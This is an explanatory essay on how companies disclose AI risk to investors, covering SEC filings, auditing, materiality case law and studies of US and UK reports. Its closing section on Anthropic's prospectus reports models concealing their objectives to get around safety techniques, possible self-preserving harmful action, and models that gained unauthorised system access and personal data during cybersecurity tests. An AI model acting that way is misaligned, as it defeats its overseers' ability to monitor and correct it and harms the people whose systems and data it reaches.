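# Disclosing AI risk in corporate reporting: content, materiality and verification

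## How companies report risk to investors

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public, known in law as issuers, have to publish regular reports on their business, their finances and the risks they face. AI risk disclosure is the part of this reporting that covers what could go wrong, for the company or for other people, because the company builds or relies on AI systems. It includes disclosure both by a bank that screens loan applications with a purchased model and by a frontier developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models in existence. Several bodies now propose that issuers say more about AI, and their proposals mostly build on reporting rules that are much older than the technology.

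### Why the law compels disclosure

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets and enforces those rules. The agency and the laws it enforces date from the aftermath of the 1929 Wall Street crash, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

The argument for mandatory disclosure starts from the fact that managers know far more about a company than its investors do. Managers see contracts, test results and complaints that shareholders don't see unless the company publishes them. Managers with bad news have a reason to withhold it, and investors who cannot tell a sound company from a troubled one have to be suspicious of both. The SEC's *What We Do* states the principle that every investor, large or small, should have certain basic facts before buying an investment and for as long as they hold it.

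The Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises the US Congress, says investors can sue over misleading statements or the omission of material facts (roughly, facts that would matter to a reasonable investor's decision). It also warns about companies publishing so much that readers cannot find what they need.

Company filings have a mixed readership. In 2020 American households owned $29 trillion of shares, more than 58 per cent of the US equity market, directly or through mutual funds and retirement accounts, according to that year's edition of the SEC's *What We Do*. Few of those households are likely to study a filing themselves, and fund managers and analysts do much of the reading for them. *How to Read Your 10-K Like an Investor* (2022), a note for securities lawyers, relays one small investor's advice to read the business description, the risk factors specific to the company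 and its industry, the whole of management's discussion, and the notes to the accounts. Large institutions care about those parts too, and SEC reviewers tend to comment on them. Journalists and researchers also study filings.

### The annual report

Most US public companies file an annual report on Form 10-K, which covers a set list of topics in a set order. Most of the narrative is governed by Regulation S-K, the SEC rules that list the non-financial content of company filings item by item. No item is specifically about AI, so a company that wants or needs to write about it must do so under a broader heading.

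Form 10-K begins with a description of the business (Item 1): its products, markets, subsidiaries, competition and the regulations that apply. Item 1A then lists the risk factors, each a statement of something that could make the investment lose value. According to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K*, a 2011 guide for ordinary investors, companies generally put the most important risks first, and in practice the section "focuses on the risks themselves, not how the company addresses those risks". An AI developer can therefore write in Item 1A that criminals might misuse its models without saying how it tests the models or whom it lets use them.

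The SEC added a separate item for cybersecurity (Item 1C) in 2023. It requires companies to describe how they handle the risk as well as the risk itself. *Your 2025 Form 10-K roadmap*, a guide from the law firm Davis Polk, lists the contents: the processes for assessing, identifying and managing cybersecurity threats, the board's oversight, management's role and expertise, and whether such threats have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to. Item 3 covers significant pending lawsuits but not ordinary litigation, so a large copyright claim over training data would go there.

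Management's discussion and analysis (MD&A, Item 7) is the executives' account of the year. It must cover known trends or uncertainties that could materially affect results, and may also cover the main business risks and what management is doing about them. If a company's costs or revenue depend heavily on AI, this section should explain how.

The audited financial statements come next, in Item 8. They consist of the income statement, balance sheet, cash flow statement and statement of stockholders' equity, with notes that explain the figures. Later items cover directors, executive pay and board independence. Most companies put that material in a separate proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting and typically file a month or two after the 10-K. Anyone looking for the director responsible for AI may therefore have to open both documents.

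### What the auditor checks and what management vouches for

An independent accountant audits the financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's position fairly, in all material respects. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the auditing standards. Its *AS 3101* requires the auditor's report to state also that management is responsible for the financial statements. At larger companies, the auditor also reports on internal control over financial reporting, the procedures that keep the accounts reliable.

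The auditor gives no opinion on the rest of the 10-K, which includes the business description, the risk factors, the cybersecurity item and the MD&A. These sections will contain nearly everything a company writes about AI. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2710*, the auditor reads this other information and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with the financial statements, but does not have to corroborate it. If the company will not correct an inconsistency, the auditor can add a paragraph to the audit report, withhold the report or resign from the engagement.

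Suppose a company writes that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. No figure in the accounts depends on that sentence, so the auditor has nothing to compare it with. An auditor who suspects a misstatement of fact should still raise it with the client. The auditing standard cautions, however, that the auditor "may not have the expertise to assess the validity of the statement" and that there may be no standards for judging it. Both caveats fit claims about AI safety well. If the auditor still has a valid basis for concern, they should suggest that the client consult someone else, such as its lawyers. If the auditor then concludes that a material misstatement remains, they should notify the audit committee in writing. An opinion on the company's AI statements would require a separate engagement, which accountants call assurance.

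Only management vouches for the unaudited parts of the 10-K. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the filing is accurate and complete. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements, and it prohibits omitting material information needed to keep the rest from being misleading. SEC staff review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years and may send the company comments, but the SEC "neither writes the 10-K nor vouches for its accuracy".

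### Event reports and the prospectus

Between annual reports, companies file quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, with unaudited financial statements, for the first three quarters of the year. They also file a Form 8-K to report certain events, usually within four business days. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* describes the main triggers, which include bankruptcy, the early end of a material contract, a large write-down, the departure of a top executive, a change of auditor, and a finding that investors should no longer rely on earlier financial statements. The 2023 cybersecurity rules added incident reporting.

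The list covers types of events, whatever their cause. A company that loses its biggest customer, for example, has to file because the lost contract is on the list. If an AI system fails badly and none of the listed consequences follows, the company may still report the failure under Item 8.01, which covers anything it considers important, but it doesn't have to. Under a separate rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), a company that gives material information to securities professionals generally has to give it to the public at the same time.

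A company selling shares to the public for the first time must file a registration statement with the SEC. The statement includes a prospectus, the document that sets out the offer for potential buyers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *SEC Securities Disclosure*, the required contents include financial statements, business risks and prospects, a description of the stock, and the management team and its pay. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes the information package for a new issue as similar to the one that listed companies prepare every year, and Regulation S-K supplies narrative items for both registration statements and annual reports. The auditor's duties differ somewhat because other standards apply to registration statements in place of AS 2710.

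The prospectus is especially important for AI because a private developer generally files neither a 10-K nor an 8-K, however capable its models are. Its prospectus may be the first document in which outsiders can read both its audited accounts and its own list of risks.

### A system under revision

The SEC is now trying to cut much of this back. Its chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K in January 2026. In a statement excerpted in PLI's *A New Day at the SEC for Regulation S-K*, he complained that current disclosure "does not always reflect information that a reasonable investor would consider important". One of several proposals since then would let companies report results twice a year instead of quarterly. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported warnings from three professional bodies that this would widen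 information gaps. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) includes the criticism that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. In November the SEC (2026) proposed reducing what companies must report on executive pay.

The SEC's May proposal, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), has the most direct bearing on outside checking. Larger issuers currently need an auditor's report on their internal controls over financial reporting. The proposal would limit this requirement to companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and at least 60 months of reporting history. About 81 per cent of public companies would be exempt, although they account for only 6.5 per cent of the total value of publicly held shares. The 60-month condition would matter more for AI than the size threshold,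 because a newly listed frontier developer would be exempt for its first five years even if it were one of the largest companies on the market.

None of this is law yet. Existing disclosure requirements remain in effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). Still, anyone asking the SEC to add disclosure items on AI is doing so at a time when the agency wants fewer items overall.

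### Counterparts abroad

In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires companies to describe their principal risks and uncertainties in a strategic report, which auditors must check for consistency with the accounts (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026, *The AI Risk Observatory*). The international standard IFRS S1 covers sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), which the EU revised in July 2026 for financial years from 2027, also cover a company's material effects on people and the environment.

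### Filings and other AI documents

AI companies also disclose a good deal about risk outside their reports to investors. A developer releasing a model often issues a system card (or model card), a technical document on how the model works, how it performed in tests and where it falls short. Some companies publish voluntary reports on "responsible AI", and some incident reports go to a regulator in confidence. Each kind of document is meant for different readers, so a company that publishes many of them may still not have told its investors what they need.

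Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a non-profit that works with companies and civil-society groups, rates how much each audience uses each type of document. The table below draws on these ratings, but its row on incident reports covers only confidential ones.

| Document | Main readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filing (10-K, 8-K, prospectus) | Investors, regulators, insurers | Account of the company's financial performance and risks |
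| Model or system card | Business customers and developers, safety researchers, regulators, insurers | Account of how one AI model or system works, its intended uses, performance and limits |
| Confidential incident report | The regulator that receives it | Record of a failure, malfunction or unintended harm |
| Voluntary responsible-AI report | Civil-society groups, workers | Account of the company's AI governance, strategy and risk management |

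The ratings are Partnership on AI's own general judgement, not a survey of readers, but they look plausible. Partnership on AI rates both safety researchers' use of securities filings and investors' use of incident reports as limited, which suggests that the two groups read few of the same documents. If a model gives dangerous help in a pre-release test, the system card might contain the test method and the score, which a researcher can interpret but most shareholders cannot. Shareholders need to know whether the result could delay the product, bring lawsuits or drive away customers, which a system card is unlikely to cover.

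Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, make a similar point about benchmark scores, which may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors. (Wallace works at Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it, so the article is not independent support for the table.) They also argue that formal reporting is more disciplined than a blog post or an occasional essay because it follows a regular schedule, covers the same topics with the same methods each year, and uses a format that allows comparison between companies. A voluntary report can have all of these qualities, but its publisher can drop an awkward topic the following year, and no executive has to certify it under securities law.

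A company that already writes about AI risk in several places still has to decide what belongs in its reports to investors. Two further questions are when the law requires it to disclose these risks and who can check what it writes, since the auditor examines little of a 10-K.

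## Materiality applied to AI risk

Materiality largely determines what a company has to tell its investors. Information is financially material if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Impact materiality covers significant effects on people, society or the environment, whether or not they cost the company anything. US securities law and the international IFRS standards use financial materiality, and the EU's sustainability standards use both.

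### The reasonable investor

The American definition of materiality comes from a takeover dispute. In 1969 National Industries bought 34 per cent of TSC Industries and placed five nominees on its board. The two companies then sent shareholders a joint statement recommending that they exchange their TSC shares for National's. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's influence and the terms of the deal. An appeals court sided with Northway, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

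In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test as too low, because almost any fact might be important to someone and managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would give the missing fact weight when voting. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the shareholder would have voted differently, only that the fact would probably have "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

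What a company must disclose therefore depends partly on what it has already published. TSC's shareholders had already read about National's 34 per cent stake and its five directors, so the Court did not think it obvious that they also needed to know that one of the five chaired the board. Similarly, a retailer that has told investors that one AI supplier runs its entire customer service may add little by naming the software version. If the retailer has not mentioned the supplier at all, its dependence on the supplier could well be material.

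AI risks mostly concern events that may never happen, so their materiality is harder to judge than that of an existing fact, such as a director's job title. The leading case on uncertain events is *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), also from the Supreme Court. Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger. Its officers had been meeting and telephoning a would-be buyer since 1976, and in December 1978 the board accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued.

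The Court extended the TSC test to fraud in share trading. For uncertain events it adopted a lower court's formula, which weighs the probability of the event against its expected magnitude "in light of the totality of the company activity". An unlikely event can therefore be material if its effect would be very large. The Court rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on price and structure. It quoted with approval a judge's view that a takeover is the most important event in a small company's life because it ends the company, so talks can become material early even though most probably fail.

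The Court in *Basic* also treated materiality and the duty to disclose as separate questions. A company's reasons for secrecy, however good, do not affect whether investors would consider the information important. A company may lawfully withhold material information unless a disclosure item covers it or the company's other statements would be misleading without it.

### No fixed percentage

Finance departments and auditors often treat an error below 5 per cent of profit as immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts this rule of thumb only as a first step in the analysis. A smaller misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, breaches a loan agreement, raises executives' bonuses or conceals an unlawful transaction. It may also be material if it concerns a part of the business that management has presented as important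 to future profits. A small misstatement about an AI division with 2 per cent of a company's sales could therefore be material if the chief executive regularly describes the division as central to future profits.

The bulletin is a limited authority on AI because it gives the staff's view, is not a Commission rule, and deals with errors in financial statements. A footnote expressly leaves open whether events may be material to investors for non-financial reasons, so the bulletin does not establish that harm to the public is material in itself.

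Companies that report under international standards apply a similar test. Under IFRS's *Appendix B Application guidance*, information is material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring" it could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of the accounts' primary users, who are investors, lenders and other creditors. Materiality depends on the information's nature, magnitude, or both. The word "obscuring" is useful for AI disclosures. The IFRS Foundation's *Definition of Material* (2018) gives examples such as vague language and information scattered through the financial statements. If a company knows that its lending model has been rejecting sound applicants and writes only that AI "may produce unintended results", it has arguably obscured the problem.

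The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) applies the same definition in its standards, but only to risks to the company's own prospects, according to its guide *Sustainability-related risks and opportunities and the disclosure of material information* (2024). Altiorem's summary of the guide adds that unlikely events with a high impact may be material, particularly when a company combines several such risks.

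### Impact materiality and the EU's double test

Partnership on AI lists civil-society organisations, governments and academics as the main readers of impact disclosures. It suggests that companies rank impacts by their scale (how grave they are), scope (how many people they reach) and remediability (whether the people affected can return to their earlier position). Companies may also consider likelihood, but their profit is not among the criteria.

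Under the EU's ESRS, a company reports from both perspectives, which is called double materiality. EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026) confirms that the July 2026 revision keeps this principle. Where no topical standard fits an AI impact, the company can write its own disclosure, and EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026) allows it to draw on other reporting frameworks.

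The revision nevertheless narrows what companies will disclose. According to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), companies "shall not" report immaterial information except in defined circumstances, whereas the draft said only that they need not. They generally do not have to assess each impact separately. They may leave out information if disclosing it would seriously prejudice their commercial position, and they report only "substantiated verified" human rights and discrimination incidents. A complaint that a hiring tool discriminates could therefore stay out of the incident count until someone verifies it, and a developer might argue that its safety test results are commercially sensitive.

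### A worked example

Suppose a company earns $1 billion a year and has a market value of $12 billion. It faces two AI risks in the coming year. Its automated billing system will very probably overcharge some customers, who will want refunds. There is also a small chance that the model behind its main product will fail so badly that damages, fines and lost customers cost the company several years' profit. The figures below are invented.

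| | Billing error | Model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 1% |
| Loss if it happens | $40 million | $3.6 billion |
| That loss against annual profit | 4% | 360% |
| That loss against company value | 0.33% | 30% |
| Expected loss (probability × loss) | $36 million | $36 million |
| Expected loss against annual profit | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Expected loss against company value | 0.3% | 0.3% |

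Few investors would treat the two risks as equivalent, even though the expected losses are identical and both are below 5 per cent of profit. Refunds of $40 million are an ordinary cost of business, but a loss of $3.6 billion could stop the dividend, breach loan agreements and force the company to sell new shares at a low price.

A formula in Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, puts a number on the difference. It calculates a risk-adjusted value (RAV) from the expected return E(X), the standard deviation σ(X), which measures how widely the outcomes vary, and a coefficient λ for how much the investor dislikes that variation:

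RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

The standard deviation is $12 million for the billing error and about $358 million for the model failure. If λ is 0.1, the billing error is as bad for the investor as a guaranteed loss of $37.2 million, and the model failure as bad as one of $71.8 million. If λ is zero, the two are equally bad. Moreira Tomei and colleagues argue that investors tend to underestimate their own λ when enthusiasm for AI is high, which would lead them to ask too little about rare, severe failures.

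There is a respectable argument on the other side. Someone who holds a thousand companies in equal amounts would lose only 0.03 per cent of the portfolio if this one lost 30 per cent of its value, and might reasonably ignore the model failure altogether. But the *Basic* formula compares the event with the company's activity, and a portfolio is no part of that. On balance the 1 per cent risk looks material, though a court could disagree, since the Supreme Court set no minimum probability. The billing error looks immaterial by size. It could still become material for one of the SEC staff's other reasons, for example if the refunds turned a small annual profit into a loss. (Whether the company must also record a loss in its accounts is a separate question with its own thresholds.)

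Risks that are immaterial individually can be material together. A company with ten independent risks like the model failure has a 9.6 per cent chance of suffering at least one within the year, and its expected loss from them is $360 million, or 3 per cent of its value. Managers who assess each risk alone and dismiss it as remote will miss this combined exposure.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

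Suppose the same company sells software that screens job applicants, and it wrongly rejects 200,000 people, who lose $1,500 each in earnings, or $300 million in total. Most of them never learn that software rejected them or which company sold it. If the company pays for 2 per cent of the harm, it loses $6 million, or 0.6 per cent of annual profit. By size alone, that loss is financially immaterial. Under impact materiality, the number of people affected would make the harm a strong candidate for disclosure.

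Companies do tell investors about the social harm AI may cause, but they usually present it as a business risk. The securities law blog post *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026) quotes filings in which companies warn that AI with a controversial effect on human rights, privacy or employment may damage their reputations. This applies financial materiality correctly, but readers can't learn from it how many people a company's AI might harm or how badly.

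### Failures seen only in testing

A developer may find in a pre-release trial that its model gives dangerous instructions or gets around its restrictions. This result can be material even though nobody has been harmed and the company has lost nothing. Under *Basic*, a merger still under discussion can likewise be material because of what it may lead to, before anyone has gained or lost anything from it.

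A test result should be judged by how much it changes the probability of a later loss. If a test raises the estimated probability of the $3.6 billion model failure from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the expected loss rises from $36 million to $180 million, which is 1.5 per cent of the company's value. If engineers fix the fault and a repeat test confirms the fix, the probability may fall back and the original result matters much less. A fault that returns after each repair deserves more weight than one that appeared once.

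Test scores are hard to convert into probabilities, but the reactions of the company and its customers can help show whether a result is material. The Court in *Basic* suggested judging how likely a merger was by looking for signs of interest at the highest corporate levels, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. By analogy, a test result that reached the board, delayed a launch or led a large customer to renegotiate is more likely to be material than one that revealed a problem a team fixed the same day. This analogy extends *Basic* beyond its facts, and a court might not accept it.

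Developers may object that outsiders would misread preliminary results. Supporters of a bright-line rule for merger talks made the same objection, and the Court answered that investors can understand that an early-stage event is uncertain. The objection is stronger for AI tests, because most investors know what a merger is and few know what a given safety score means, but that is a reason to explain the score. Under current US law, a better reason for silence is that no disclosure item requires companies to report these results. A company can't rely on that reason once it tells investors that its models pass rigorous safety tests, because omitting a material failure could make the statement misleading.

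### Catastrophes and the capped loss

Shareholders have limited liability. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its shares may become worthless, but its creditors and victims generally cannot pursue the shareholders for the rest. For an event with probability *p* that causes damage *L*, at a company worth *V*, the shareholders' expected loss is therefore at most

*p* × min(*L*, *V*)

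where min(*L*, *V*) is whichever of the two amounts is smaller. Take a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster at the $12 billion company. If the damage is $12 billion and the company has to pay all of it, the shareholders' expected loss is $12 million. If the damage is $1.2 trillion, their expected loss is still $12 million, while the expected damage to everyone has risen from $12 million to $1.2 billion. Lenders can lose money after the shares are worthless, so the cap is somewhat higher under the IFRS definition, which counts them among the primary users. It is still tiny compared with the damage.

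A catastrophe can still be material under the cap, because an event that destroys the company is about as large as an event can be under the *Basic* formula. If its probability were 1 per cent, investors' expected loss of $120 million, together with the prospect of losing everything, would make a strong case for disclosure. But because of the cap, investors have the same financial reason to ask about a disaster that only bankrupts the company as about one that also kills a million people. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, their expected loss is only $1.2 million, and a company could plausibly leave the risk out even though the expected damage to everyone, using the trillion-dollar figure, is still $120 million.

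The puzzle is hardest for human extinction. Ervine asks, only half joking, who could sue if it happened, since "investment" risk assumes that people can still invest. But Ervine also points out that the heads of the leading AI companies have speculated about extinction in public, so a prospectus would look strange if it included promises to transform the world for the better but left out the possibility of ending it. Ervine's post is from February 2026, when the business press was reporting that three AI companies were racing to sell shares to the public.

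Information about extinction risk is of little use for trading, because selling the shares would not save anyone from extinction. But the TSC test concerned a shareholder's vote, and shareholders have some influence over how much risk the company takes because they elect its directors. A reasonable shareholder might well consider the danger important when voting. It is uncertain whether a court would accept an interest that has so little to do with the value of the shares.

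### Whether investor materiality is enough

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want AI oversight to start from what is material to investors. They would judge AI by its effects on a company's operations, customers and financial results, which courts and investors already understand, and leave abstract measures of capability aside. In its strongest form, the argument that this is enough to bring AI safety into the open has three premises:

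1. A serious AI safety failure is costly to the company responsible.
2. A reasonable investor would want to know about a risk of such a large cost.
3. Companies have to disclose what a reasonable investor would want to know.

If all three are true, serious safety risks will appear in company filings. Strauss and colleagues also expect markets to offer cheaper capital to companies that govern AI well and to punish those that manage its risks badly. They do not think present rules deliver this, so they ask for SEC guidance, new AI disclosure items, enforcement, and changes that would bring large private developers into the reporting system. Moreira Tomei and colleagues, who also favour market pressure, say they do not claim it can protect society alone.

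The second premise is close to the legal definition of materiality and is hard to dispute, except where the probability is very low. The third is too strong as a description of US law, because a company can lawfully withhold a material fact that no disclosure item covers. Adding a disclosure item on AI would largely fix this.

The first premise is the weak one. The screening software did $300 million of harm but cost its maker $6 million. The capped loss shows the same gap between total harm and the company's loss, on a larger scale. Economists use the term externalities for costs that fall on people outside the transaction. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return in their formula is the private return, which leaves out externalities unless someone adds them. If an AI risk is serious mainly because of uncompensated harm, investors can be told everything that affects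 their money and still not hear of that risk.

Defenders of the first premise can reply that lawsuits bring the cost back to the company. Strauss and colleagues cite a law firm's tracker that listed 92 AI cases in the US in 2025. They also count securities class actions over false or misleading statements about AI, with 7 in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 by October. They call this growth nearly exponential, but two full years and part of a third are too short a period to support that. These class actions also compensate investors, so they do little for a rejected job applicant. *Garcia v. Character.AI & Google*, which a court allowed to proceed in May 2025, is a better example for the defenders because it seeks to hold the companies responsible for harm to a user. It concerns a teenager's suicide that a chatbot's messages allegedly encouraged. Lawsuits can work this way when the victim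 is identifiable and the harm can be traced to the product. They are less effective when the harm is spread thinly across many people, and they cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay.

Harm that breaks no law can still damage a company's reputation. Customers may leave and staff may refuse to work for it, but only if they know about the harm. Managers who expect a problem to stay hidden will put the reputational damage near zero, decide that the problem is immaterial and leave it out of the filing, which helps to keep it hidden. The materiality test partly addresses this, since an investor would surely want to know a fact that would drive customers away if it came out, but the managers who apply the test have the most to lose from publication.

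Another reply is that investors who own a slice of the whole market, such as large index funds, bear much of the externality themselves. Suppose a fund owns 5 per cent of every listed company. One company saves $10 million by skipping safety tests, and the resulting failure costs other listed companies $100 million. The fund gains $0.5 million on the first company and loses $5 million on the rest, so information about the externality has financial value to the fund. The argument carries some weight because many households hold shares through funds.

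Existing definitions of materiality don't easily cover losses elsewhere in a fund's portfolio. The IFRS sustainability standards cover risks to the reporting company's own prospects, and the *Basic* formula measures an event against that company's activity. An index fund also can't readily sell one company's shares, so it has to rely on its votes and on private pressure. Its financial interest extends only to harm that reaches other companies it owns. Impact materiality would still cover the 200,000 rejected applicants, who may barely affect the fund's returns because employers hired other people.

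## What companies say about AI risk now

Most large listed companies now mention AI among their risks, but few explain in detail what could go wrong or what they are doing about it. The best evidence comes from two large studies, one of how often US companies mention AI in their risk factors and the other of how specifically UK companies write about it.

### Mentions in US filings

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, collected more than 30,000 Form 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for the reporting years 2020 to 2024. They searched the filings for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", and noted where in the filing each match appeared. The share of companies using such a term in their risk factors rose from about 4 per cent in 2020 to over 43 per cent in 2024, with most of the growth after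 2022.

When the researchers checked 385 of the search's matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how much the search missed. It would miss, for example, a bank that writes only about its "automated underwriting platform". Some matches in the risk factors also did not describe a risk. In a sample of 495 sentences that the researchers read closely, 51 were headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI".

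About 26 per cent of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business, while only 7 per cent did the reverse. Some in the first group are probably worried about how others use AI. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that attackers were using AI to make cyberattacks more sophisticated. Other companies may have added a sentence because their competitors had one, but a keyword count cannot show which companies had which motive.

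Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the 2024 filings of 50 companies: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. Legal risks took up the most space, averaging 11 sentences per filing, followed by competitive risks with eight. Risks to society, such as fraud, bias and unreliable output, averaged five. None of the 50 companies mentioned AI's environmental harm, the jobs it might displace or dangerous capabilities in the models.

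The technology companies tended to attribute social harm to outsiders. Meta warned that it might not know or be able to control what third parties do with its AI. Cognizant, an IT services company, warned more concretely that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias is costly and could reduce its profit margins. The researchers found generic language in all three groups but had no systematic way to measure it, so they could not tell how much of the growth since 2020 is boilerplate.

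*In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*, from the business research group The Conference Board, reports that 83 per cent of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk as of December 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. An earlier count by The Conference Board (2025), based on filings available by mid-August, was 72 per cent. Most large companies file their 10-K early in the year, so new filings alone may not explain a rise of 11 points in four months. The group also defines AI broadly, including robotics and automation as well as language models, according to Fortune (2025).

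Other counts of the same companies measure different things. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) reports that the number of S&P 500 companies using any AI term anywhere in the 10-K rose from 55 in fiscal 2019 to 444 in fiscal 2024. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* cites an Autonomy Institute review in which 380 of 503 filings had added or expanded AI risk factors in 2025. Companies are evidently revising this text every year, though longer risk factors are not necessarily more informative.

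### How specific UK reports are

In a study published in October 2026, Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure how informative companies' statements about AI are. They gathered 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK listed companies published from 2020 to early 2026, and used a keyword filter to extract 24,189 passages about AI, each with the two paragraphs before and after it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash language model then labelled each passage by whether it described the company's use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier, or harm that AI had already caused. It also rated how specific the passages on use, risk and suppliers were on a three-level scale.

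| Rating | Definition | Example for AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Could appear unchanged in almost any report | AI is changing fast and may affect the business |
| Moderate | Names a specific area of risk, without the mechanism or the company's response | AI regulation may affect the company's compliance duties |
| Substantive | Describes a specific mechanism, and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | The company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date |

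In 2025, 643 of 1,561 reports (41.2 per cent) mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8 per cent in 2020. Jaworski and Sutton classed the risk disclosure as substantive in only 67 of the 2025 reports, or 4.3 per cent of the total, compared with 0.3 per cent in 2020. Among the reports that mentioned AI risk, roughly 11 per cent contained pure boilerplate. In nearly 79 per cent, the typical passage was moderate, meaning that the company named a real area of risk without elaborating.

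The 4.3 per cent figure is based on giving each report the most common rating among its passages. A report with one substantive passage and three moderate ones therefore counts as moderate, so the share of reports with at least one substantive passage on AI risk is probably higher than 4.3 per cent.

To check the model's labels, one person labelled 474 passages from 30 reports by hand. The model found 97 per cent of the passages that the person had marked as risk, and the person had also marked 82 per cent of the passages that the model marked as risk. Jaworski and Sutton also measured agreement using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of labels that both the person and the model chose by the number that either chose, so that 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.73 for the main labels but only 0.33 for the ten categories of risk, such as cybersecurity or workforce effects.

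Even these scores may be somewhat too high. The researchers reviewed every disagreement between the human and machine labels and chose the label they judged correct, so the reference labels are not independent of the machine's. Only one person labelled the passages, which all came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024. The scores also cover what a passage is about, not how specific it is. Jaworski and Sutton call the specificity rating approximate and say the line between "moderate" and "substantive" is subjective.

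The 41.2 per cent figure is therefore more reliable than the 4.3 per cent figure, but a wide gap would remain even with a good deal of error. If the model had missed half of the substantive reports, their true share would still be below 9 per cent.

Larger companies are much more likely to mention AI risk in their reports. In 2025, 57.8 per cent of reports from companies on London's Main Market mentioned it, compared with 6.4 per cent from those on AIM, the exchange's lightly regulated market for smaller companies.

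### Anthropic's prospectus

The prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made public on 26 October 2026 is among the more detailed disclosures. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Any fast-growing technology company might give many of the same warnings. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the loss of key staff, dependence on a few large customers and a shortage of computing power.

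Anthropic's warnings about AI itself go much further than anything in the 50 US filings. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a statement that the company's most capable models have already shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also warns that AI systems might take harmful actions on their own and at scale, because their goals differ from what people intended or because they act to preserve themselves.

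Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes a less familiar group of risks concerning Anthropic's ability to supervise its own models. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic expects that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". The models also write much of the company's code and carry out some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect misalignment.

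Some passages describe past incidents. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and reached an individual's personal information. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. This account is much more specific than the moderate passages that make up most UK disclosure, because it describes how the failure unfolded.

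Mills reports $750 billion in computing commitments, but the passages on catastrophe that the press has quoted from the prospectus give neither a probability nor an estimate of the loss. The closest they come is a warning, quoted by Nolan, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. That is a personal estimate about AI in general, so it could not simply serve as a forecast for one company's products, but it is much more specific than the prospectus's warning.

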